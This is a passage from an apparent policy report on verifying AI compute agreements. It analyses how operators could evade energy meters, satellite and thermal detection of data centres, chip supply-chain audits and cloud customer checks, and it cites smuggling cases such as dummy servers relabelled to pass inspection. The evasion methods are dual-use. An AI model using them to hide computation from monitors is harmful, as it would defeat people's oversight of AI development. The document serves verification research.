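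The figure is a worst case. It assumes that the operator can reach the lowest-energy value of everything at once, and that operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful, count as hidden work. If the hidden work must also use the 16-bit format, β falls to 0.66. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, a schedule was built that did the declared work with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden operations. The total stayed within the limit for honest work, and the hidden part came to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The most an operator can hide from this monitor on an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

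The same meter can thus be good at detecting training but bad at measuring how much takes place. To hide the rhythm, the operator has to interfere with the synchronisation that makes large-scale training efficient, or put a large energy store between the chips and the meter. To hide the amount, it only has to make its declared work use less energy than the monitor must allow for, which doesn't slow the work and may even save electricity. In Swire's terms, the rhythm is a wall of known height, while the energy total is closer to a hidden pit that the operator has already found. A power meter is therefore much better suited to enforcing a ban on large-scale training than a limit on the amount.

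The monitor can do better on quantity if it knows more than the energy total. In the table, each row adds to the one above it:

| What the monitor knows | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and memory use, and the energy cost of the declared work from running it again | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a tested piece of a real AI model | 0.071 |
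| That the chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

Much of the fall to 0.059 comes from assumptions about the operator. The third row excludes low-energy operations that the meter can't rule out. The second row assumes that the monitor's hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. The paper reports differences of 2–3% between A100s of the same model and doesn't compare different kinds of chip. Its energy readings come from the chip's own counter, and it doesn't extend the bound to a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to spread its work across thousands of chips.

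The clock speed is the most immediate obstacle. It determines the voltage, and an operator that could secretly vary both would regain most of the room to hide computation that re-execution had removed, leaving β at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, but the authors know of no method that a monitor could use today.

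## Can a large AI data centre be hidden from satellites, thermal cameras and energy records?

A power meter helps only at a site that the monitor already knows about. If an operator secretly builds another data centre, the monitor has to find it through satellite or drone images, permit records or electricity company data, none of which require the operator's consent. But the operator can study these methods, because one of the groups that does this best publishes most of its methods.

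### Where the heat goes

Nearly all the power a data centre draws leaves it as heat, because chips don't store energy and the data signals sent out of the building carry almost none. The operator can choose only where the heat goes and how concentrated it is.

Wasil and colleagues call the heat of computing equipment difficult to mask, though they also mention pumping it into a large body of water. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 megajoules, so a river flowing at 500 cubic metres a second could absorb a gigawatt of heat and warm by only half a degree. A thermal camera could easily miss that change because it measures surface temperature, not total heat. Masking the heat this way would still be difficult, because the operator would need a river of that size and, if the water left the site ten degrees warmer than it entered, pumps that move 24 cubic metres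 a second.

Small sites are much easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 NVIDIA H100 chips need about 6 megawatts. One ordinary water main could carry that heat away, with the water warming by the same ten degrees.

An operator can also mix its data centre's heat with heat from another facility, for instance by putting the data centre inside a power plant. A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity typically sheds about 2,000 megawatts of waste heat. A 100-megawatt data centre on the same site would add 5% to that, which would be hard to pick out from above. But it would use 10% of the electricity the plant used to send to the grid, so anyone with the grid's records could notice the shortfall.

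### From fans to chips

The most detailed public method is in *Methodology*, which the research group Epoch AI publishes with its database of large AI data centres. The database currently lists 99 sites. According to Epoch AI, their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts, and the sites as a whole, including cooling, can draw 20.4 gigawatts. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 gigawatts.

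The first lead usually comes from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or a third-party database. Analysts then search satellite pictures of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation, where high-voltage power lines end. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show a fan, but they show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. To see the fans, analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

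They then use the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of each cooling unit to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Epoch AI fitted its model for this to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

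Power supplies and lights give off heat too, so the power of the computing equipment (IT power) is somewhat less than the cooling capacity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

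The last step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 where it lacks better data, a figure taken from an NVIDIA rack of B200 chips. Each B200 in that rack has a rated power of about 1,200 watts, so one chip accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts. A site with a gigawatt of total power and a peak PUE of 1.2 has 833 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 399,000 chips.

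Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power use assumes that analysts know which chips it has. Epoch AI measures capacity by the equivalent number of H100s. By its figures, the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has about 480. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. With the chips used in Memphis, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000. Analysts can't tell from pictures of cooling equipment which figure is right, and an operator could replace its chips without changing anything on the roof.

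### Permits, generators and thermal images

In the United States, a company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often lists their number and capacity. Gas turbines also need a permit. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used turbine permits, land-use maps and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of the sites on its map. Permits are especially useful for learning about plans, which satellites can't photograph, although the plans sometimes change.

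Analysts also want to know whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* uses parked cars and coloured smears over many of the cooling fans as evidence. Such smears appear in satellite images when something moves during the exposure, which suggests the fans were spinning.

Thermal cameras give more direct evidence. The British company SatVu photographed a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, from orbit. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that analysts could tell from the image which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. According to DataCentreNews UK, the resolution is 3.5 metres by day or night, and SatVu wants enough satellites to pass over a site up to 20 times a day. But the company had no satellite in orbit when it released the picture, and Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with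 HotSat-2* reports that the camera that took it had failed, so for now this is more a demonstration than a monitoring system.

Drones can take thermal pictures from closer than satellites can. Epoch AI sometimes uses such pictures, and so does an investigator in a PBS film about American data centres. Drones are an option for a domestic regulator or a journalist, but hardly for a rival state.

The Rockdale image also illustrates that a monitor can't tell from heat alone whether a site is mining Bitcoin or running AI, because both turn electricity into heat.

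### How good the estimates are

Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Epoch AI found smaller errors in practice, with the model's estimates falling between 77% and 118% of reference values, but it had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch AI also says, more cautiously, that 80% of estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the gigawatt site above, that gives a range of 285,000 to 559,000 chips.

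Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, six estimates of power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

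All of these figures come from companies that weren't trying to hide. They were what the first section calls uninformed operators, or at least unconcerned ones. Nobody has published a detection rate for operators who deliberately conceal a site. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This isn't a detection rate either, because Epoch AI prioritises large and recent sites and doesn't try to list every small one.

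### What an operator gains from reading the method

The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the satellite images. This omission probably does little to protect the monitoring method, because companies that build data centres know what cooling equipment looks like from above.

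The operator can change the equipment that observers look for. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon presumably chose the design for ordinary engineering reasons. Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but an operator that cared more about secrecy than cost could spread its chips over a larger floor. Backup generators are also becoming a weaker clue, even when no one is trying to hide a site, because their capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly often well below peak power.

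The choice of site probably matters more. Moving into an existing industrial building avoids most of the visible construction, and a government can exempt its own projects from permits. The lack of a permit in an online database is therefore very weak evidence that a rival state has not built a data centre.

Timing activity around satellite passes is less useful to the operator. If the data centre shut down for an hour at each pass, one pass a day would take up about 4% of its computing time, but 20 passes would leave only about four hours a day to compute. Construction takes too long to fit between passes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene project takes about two years and a few thousand construction workers, any of whom might reveal it.

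The operator can't change how much heat a given number of chips produces at full power. The table uses the B200 figures above and assumes cooling towers like those in Omaha, which each remove about 30 megawatts of heat.

| IT power of one site | B200 chips | Cooling towers needed | Compared with New York City's peak demand | Sites needed for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 MW | 2,900 | a fifth of one | 0.05% | 167 |
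| 100 MW | 48,000 | 4 | 0.9% | 10 |
| 1,000 MW | 479,000 | 34 | 9% | 1 |

A 6-megawatt data centre need not look unusual, but a one-gigawatt data centre needs a power supply of that size and space for 34 large cooling towers or equivalent cooling equipment.

### One large site or many small ones

An operator that can't hide a gigawatt of computing at one site might be able to hide it across many smaller ones. The obstacle is that chips normally exchange updates at every training step, over very fast links to neighbouring chips. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each and a step takes ten seconds. If each site sends a full set of updates at every step, it needs a connection of 1.6 terabits a second. If it sends them only every hundred steps, it needs 16 gigabits a second, which a commercial fibre line can carry. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges,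 so training may need more steps.

The evidence that a large training run can be split among sites is encouraging for the operator but incomplete. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres while exchanging updates at every step, but it used its own high-capacity network and had no need to hide the sites. By late 2024, methods that need much less communication had been shown to work mostly in small academic experiments. Scher and Thiergart expect them to become good enough for a determined state. Their illustration is a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000, which they assume would cost 30% more than at a single site.

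Some violations would need only one site. At the speed assumed in the first section, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a 6-megawatt site with 5,000 chips would take 58 days to perform 10^25 operations, matching the largest training runs of 2024. All 20 sites together would perform ten times as many operations in 29 days, or 38 with the 30% penalty, and would draw about 120 megawatts in total.

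Small sites are also becoming more capable. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If both trends continued, the effective computation available from 6 megawatts would multiply by 4.8 every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Monitors can therefore still look for very large buildings if they want to watch whoever is ahead, but keeping everybody below a fixed level of ability would require looking for smaller and smaller sites.

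Having many sites creates a different risk for the operator, because the monitor may need to find only one to prove a violation. To use invented numbers, if each of 20 sites independently has a 5% chance of discovery, the monitor has a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, the chance is 18%. But discoveries may not be independent. If the operator uses the same design everywhere, finding one site makes the others easier to recognise, just as the Amazon building in Indiana made those in Mississippi easier to recognise. A new design for each site would avoid this but cost more.

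### Should monitors look for buildings or track chips?

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips. They argue that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips, since about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity and the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that could each supply tens of megawatts or more. This is convincing for a single small site. They also think that a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of capacity across many sites for a training run, but their evidence for this is weaker. The reactors and existing data centres show that a state could find the electricity, but not that it could build and staff dozens of sites without anyone noticing.

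Their second argument is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized site would waste most of their time and annoy governments that run classified networks there. This argument also depends on the size of the sites being inspected. There are hundreds or thousands of sites above 5 megawatts, but Epoch AI's list has only two AI data centres above 1,000 megawatts, and inspectors could visit both in a week.

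The third argument is that only a few companies can make advanced chips, in fewer than 20 factories. This argument applies to data centres of any size, provided there are good records of where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart would still search for buildings, and they think it may be enough for domestic rules, where companies are less determined to cheat.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also give satellite and infrared images a minor role. They think the images could help in choosing which suspicious sites to inspect, but doubt that the images would reveal a data centre that is underwater or otherwise well hidden, or training spread over many small clusters. They add that few companies have experience of building data centres underwater, so an operator that hired one would give more outsiders a chance to report the project. Building underground,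 or disguising the data centre as another kind of facility, avoids that problem but would still probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that spreading training over many sites carries almost no penalty, and concludes that small data centres need checking too. They think outside observation can't do this, because it shows only a site's rough scale, not what its chips compute. They would use it to catch omissions from a state's declared list of data centres. A rival could compare the list with its own picture of the power grid and ask about any large loads that are missing. This would expose the declaring state's infrastructure and reveal how much the rival can see. Harack and colleagues suggest making the comparison inside a secure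 system that returns only the result, but they acknowledge that carefully chosen questions could still extract secrets.

Hiding a new, purpose-built site above ground probably becomes implausible between 100 and 300 megawatts. At 300 megawatts, the operator needs the equivalent of about ten of the Omaha towers, a large power connection and some 140,000 chips, and has to build the site in view of satellites whose images are free. This range is a judgement based on the size of the equipment, and nobody has tested it. An operator could hide a larger site beside a power station or an aluminium smelter. Even then, a gigawatt site would be visible as a very large user of power, though the monitor would need an inspection to find out what the power was for.

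Satellites and grid records are unlikely to reveal a data centre that uses less than about 10 megawatts if a competent state is hiding it. Twenty sites of about 10 megawatts can together do a large training run, but the operator first has to obtain 100,000 chips.

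## Do chip supply-chain records hold up against people who know how they are checked?

Almost every operator has to buy its AI chips, and a chip usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on, leaving a record each time. The United States relies heavily on these records to enforce its export controls. Since 2022 it has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to stop buyers elsewhere from passing them on to China. Most of the evidence about falsified chip records comes from this enforcement. Brokers and resellers working for an operator usually do the falsifying.

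### From the factory to the end user

A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC for Nvidia's chips, prints many copies of a design on each silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Nvidia typically sells its chips to partners that build them into servers, often with eight chips each. The servers then go to AI companies and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers.

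| Step | Record | Who makes it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers processed, working dies, name of the customer | Foundry | A customer ordering for somebody else |
| Packaging | Dies and memory used, finished chips, scrap | Packaging plant | The plant, by overstating scrap |
| Chip designer | Serial numbers, sales to server makers | Designer | Staff who approve sales |
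| Server maker | Server serial numbers, stated end user | Server maker, from the buyer's documents | Sales staff, the buyer |
| Distributor or reseller | Invoices, customs declarations | Reseller, shipper | Either of them |
| End user | Leases, inventories, inspection reports | Buyer, inspector | The buyer, a corrupt inspector |

The records lower in the table depend more on the word of the people being checked. A foundry counts wafers because it charges for them, and a customer that received too few would complain. A reseller's description of its customer has no such safeguard. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, report that anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and that exposing one can take years. Chinese sellers told journalists that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

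Exporters have little reason to look closely at their sales, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. In mid-2025, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice summarises the allegations in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no trial has tested the prosecutors' account.

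They allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use, and that after Super Micro delivered them, Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the only figure the department gives for diverted servers is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes an allegation that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, and puts the total purchase at about 80,000 chips.

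According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which draws on the indictment, the large orders led Super Micro's compliance staff to hold back shipments and begin audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

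The defendants also allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of dummy servers that looked like Super Micro's products but didn't work. Company auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies and their boxes, while surveillance cameras filmed them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of lying to the Commerce officer during the visit. The Department of Justice calls the relabelling an attempt to pass the inspection, so it isn't clear whether the officer was deceived.

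Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

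If the allegations are true, the dummies were meant to exploit how the inspections worked. A serial number identifies a server but isn't secret, so anyone who has the real machine can copy the number or move the sticker. An inspection that compares stickers with a list therefore fails against anyone who knows that inspectors read stickers.

A better inspection would test something that a replica lacks, for example by picking a few boxes at random and switching the machines on. The operator could respond by keeping some real servers in the warehouse, but this limits how many it can divert. If a tenth of the servers are dummies, testing 20 at random finds at least one 88% of the time, and if half are dummies, the inspector will almost certainly find one. The test needs an honest inspector, because a "friendly" one could choose boxes that hold real servers.

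Another check, which needs no access to the servers, is whether a company has the power and cooling to run the chips it bought. By the power figures in the previous section, 80,000 chips of the kinds in this case would draw more than 100 megawatts if they were running. A false lease can suggest that a company has room for that many chips, but the site would still lack the substation and cooling equipment they need. Company-1 could say that its servers were still in storage, but that would be harder to believe if it kept buying more.

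### Real chips, checked once

Testing whether chips are real doesn't help if someone moves them after the inspection. Grunewald and Fist describe an order for about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million, that a Chinese company placed through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a local data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The chips stayed there for some weeks before going to China. Every label was presumably genuine, and the chips would have worked if anyone had tested them.

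Repeated visits on random dates would make this harder, because the buyer would have to keep its chips in place or bring them back. Six officers can't make many such visits, which is one reason Grunewald and Fist want location verification built into chips.

Buyers can also plan around a published threshold. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, with illegally exporting servers to China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that company staff had to check customers' premises only for purchases of more than eight high-end servers. Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The eight sent through Japan and Hong Kong match the largest purchase that avoids an on-site check, though this may be a coincidence.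 The prosecutors also describe the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, so the alleged weak point in this case was much higher in the supply chain than the customer checks.

### What outsiders can find in public records

Outside researchers can read records that buyers and customs authorities publish, though they can't inspect warehouses. In *Covert Compute*, written for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. She found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. She also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

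The shipments average only about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Together, the two findings total about $15 million, or 0.6% of what Company-1 allegedly bought. Kondi says her figures almost certainly understate the flow, because the procurement records cover only about six months and she counted only chips the documents name.

Searching Chinese procurement records for the names of restricted chips works at present because selling these chips is legal inside China, so a university there has little reason to conceal its purchase. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) finds that buyers often include restricted chips in large orders with many other products, which already makes the chips harder to spot. Buyers who know about the searches can easily leave out the chips' names and model numbers. The detection rate against these buyers is probably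 close to zero.

IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An H200 in a Chinese laboratory is therefore no longer evidence of smuggling unless the researcher can also show that nobody had a licence to send it.

Kondi's third and much larger subject is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through 2025, reportedly making it the largest importer of such hardware in Southeast Asia. Kondi traces a network of owners who may have ties to China, but ownership alone doesn't establish where the chips went. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that the number of imported chips didn't match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed, and Singapore's government is investigating.

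According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it surveyed the sites. That leaves 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a site. US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Still, comparing the two totals raised a question about tens of thousands of chips, far more than any search for suspicious documents had.

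### Estimating what nobody found

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy from resellers and through real cloud companies that serve as fronts.

The first route multiplies the number of sellers in China by their average sales. Journalists had found about 70 sellers, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150. For average sales, it uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million. The model gives these extremes a low probability, but they show how uncertain the estimate is.

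Epoch AI, which covers a longer period, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. These figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely.

The estimate combines two calculations. The supply-side calculation starts with a dozen alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other calculation starts from the Chinese resale market and gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the resale calculation's structure and data comes from Grunewald and Fist. The same is true of a third estimate, 452,000, by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

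The supply-side figure depends mainly on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch AI assumes this share is probably between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases moved 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 187,500 if 80% of smuggling had been detected, 600,000 if 25% had, and 1.5 million if 10% had. Counting the known cases more carefully can't show which total is right. A rise in the number of known cases can't show this either, because it could result from more smuggling or better policing.

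Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two lists. If customs officers find 40 smuggling schemes, journalists find 30, and ten are on both lists, the journalists found a quarter of the schemes known to customs. If they also found a quarter of all schemes, there are 120 in total. But this estimate assumes that a scheme's chance of getting on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. Smugglers who know how both groups search will tend to avoid both, so the true number would be higher than 120, and investigators can't tell from the lists how much higher.

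Random inspections would give a better estimate, because they include buyers whom nobody suspects. If BIS thoroughly inspected 300 buyers chosen at random and found that none had diverted chips, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all buyers had. That holds only if buyers can't fool inspectors with dummy servers or by moving the chips out the next day. The 1% is also a share of buyers, not chips, and one buyer like Company-1 could divert more chips than hundreds of small ones.

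Epoch AI's detection rate also counts every diversion that eventually comes to light, but a treaty would need earlier detection. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they may learn about years of earlier shipments, but by then the chips are already in use.

### Balancing the books from the factory down

Records from the top of the chain offer a way to look for missing chips without first suspecting anyone. Few factories make advanced chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A monitor with access to their records could compare the number of chips made with the number that owners declare. Nuclear inspectors do the same with uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". For chips,

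missing = holdings at the start + production − scrap − holdings at the end.

In the invented example below, all of one company's chips belong to declared owners, and the monitor's only production record is the number of wafers. The uncertainties are standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error.

| | Chips | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of the year | 500,000 | included below |
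| Made during the year | + 1,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | − 60,000 | 4,000 |
| Holdings at the end of the year | − 1,420,000 | 3,000 for both counts together |
| Missing | 20,000 | 13,000 |

The three errors are independent, so together they come to √(12,000² + 4,000² + 3,000²) = 13,000 chips. The largest comes from estimating the share of dies on each wafer that worked. If the true share is 80%, misjudging it by one percentage point changes the total by 12,500 chips.

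The missing 20,000 chips are only about 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Even if nobody diverted any chips, a gap at least that large would appear in about 6% of years. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the monitor has to set its alarm threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, or about 30,000 chips. It would then detect a diversion of 20,000 chips only 22% of the time. At the speed assumed in the first section, 20,000 chips could do 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

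If inspectors count finished chips as they leave the packaging plant, the error in production almost disappears, and the total uncertainty falls to √(4,000² + 3,000²), or 5,000 chips. The threshold drops to about 12,000, and the monitor detects a diversion of 20,000 chips 95% of the time. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them individually and none are lost as residue in pipes.

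Records from the memory maker, a separate company, provide a second count of the chips. If each chip needs eight memory stacks, a million chips need eight million, plus some for waste. A packaging plant that hid 50,000 chips would also have to explain what happened to 400,000 stacks, or persuade the memory maker to falsify its records too.

An operator that knows the threshold can take fewer chips each year to try to stay below it. Taking 20,000 a year for five years would remove 100,000. If each year's measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel, and inspectors using the cruder method would detect the diversion from the five-year balance about 87% of the time. But if the same error recurs every year because the factory consistently understates how many of its dies work, the chance of detection stays at 22%. Combining many years of balances therefore helps much less against someone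 who can bias a measurement than against random error. An operator could also hide diverted chips by reporting them as scrap, unless inspectors see the broken chips.

The balance also depends on an accurate count of the chips at the end of the supply chain. If inspectors had accepted Company-1's dummies as real servers, its declared holdings would have matched its purchases. Inspectors can use good factory records to work out how many chips they should find, but someone still has to verify that the objects in the warehouse are those chips.

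Grunewald and Fist propose a database that would connect the two ends of the supply chain. Anyone who moved more than 100 controlled items to or from a foreign place or owner would have to tell BIS within a month. Someone who knew the rule could keep each transfer to 100 or fewer, but moving 100,000 chips that way would take at least 1,000 transactions, each with paperwork and people who might talk. A false report would also have to match the reports of the previous and next owners. The database would make smuggling slower and riskier even though its threshold is public.

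### Chips the monitor never counted

Upstream records can be wrong about who ordered a chip but right about how many the factory made. Huawei, which the United States had cut off from TSMC, got around TSMC's weak checks on end customers, according to SemiAnalysis. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made two to three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Each finished Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about 75% survive packaging, so the dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made. Comparing that number with the number of finished chips would have helped if someone had asked the supposed customer to show them.

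The balance also can't account for chips that left the factory before counting began. Epoch AI's estimates of past smuggling span a range of more than a million H100-equivalents, so a monitor that started today wouldn't know how many chips were already in undeclared hands, though it could still detect new diversions. The hidden stock would lose value as chips aged and faster ones appeared, but that would take years.

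Domestic production is a more lasting problem. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei, and US officials have no access to its production records. Suppose the monitor in the example must also estimate the output of a factory it can't enter, and puts it at 300,000 chips, with an uncertainty of 100,000. The combined uncertainty is then about 101,000, whether the error everywhere else is 13,000 or 5,000. About 400,000 chips would have to be missing for the monitor to have a 95% chance of noticing. It can keep a separate balance for foreign chips, but that balance may show no missing chips while an undeclared data centre runs entirely on domestic ones.

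Export records don't cover chips made in China, but this has mattered less so far than it might have because foreign chips have been better. Grunewald and Fist found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, and they rated the best export-restricted chip as two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one. As that difference narrows, export records will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. A treaty could fix this by giving inspectors the same access to Chinese factories as to factories elsewhere, but they would then also have to look for undeclared factories.

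## What do cloud customer checks show once customers know the rules?

An operator that can't buy chips without attracting attention may be able to rent them from a cloud company (the provider). Customers use the provider's chips over the internet and pay by the hour or under long contracts. They never receive a shipment, so the supply-chain records end at the provider. But the customer is in the operator's position because it decides what the chips compute, and the provider can tell a monitor a good deal about the customer.

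*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries that keep records, verify customers' claims and, if necessary, cut customers off. These customer checks are called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking.

| What the provider checks | Where the information comes from | How an informed customer can respond |
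|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration papers, contact details | Rent through a front company |
| Ownership | Company registers, the customer's own statements | Add holding companies or nominee owners |
| Payment | Banks and card companies | Pay through a third party |
| Location | Billing address, network addresses | Connect through another country |
| Volume of use | The provider's own meters and invoices | Split the work among accounts or providers |

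The first four rows depend on documents or connections that the customer supplies, whereas the provider measures volume itself. A customer that lies about its identity still can't convince an honest provider that it used 100 chips if the provider switched on 1,000 and billed it for them.

### From a proposal to a licence requirement

For years, US export law let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

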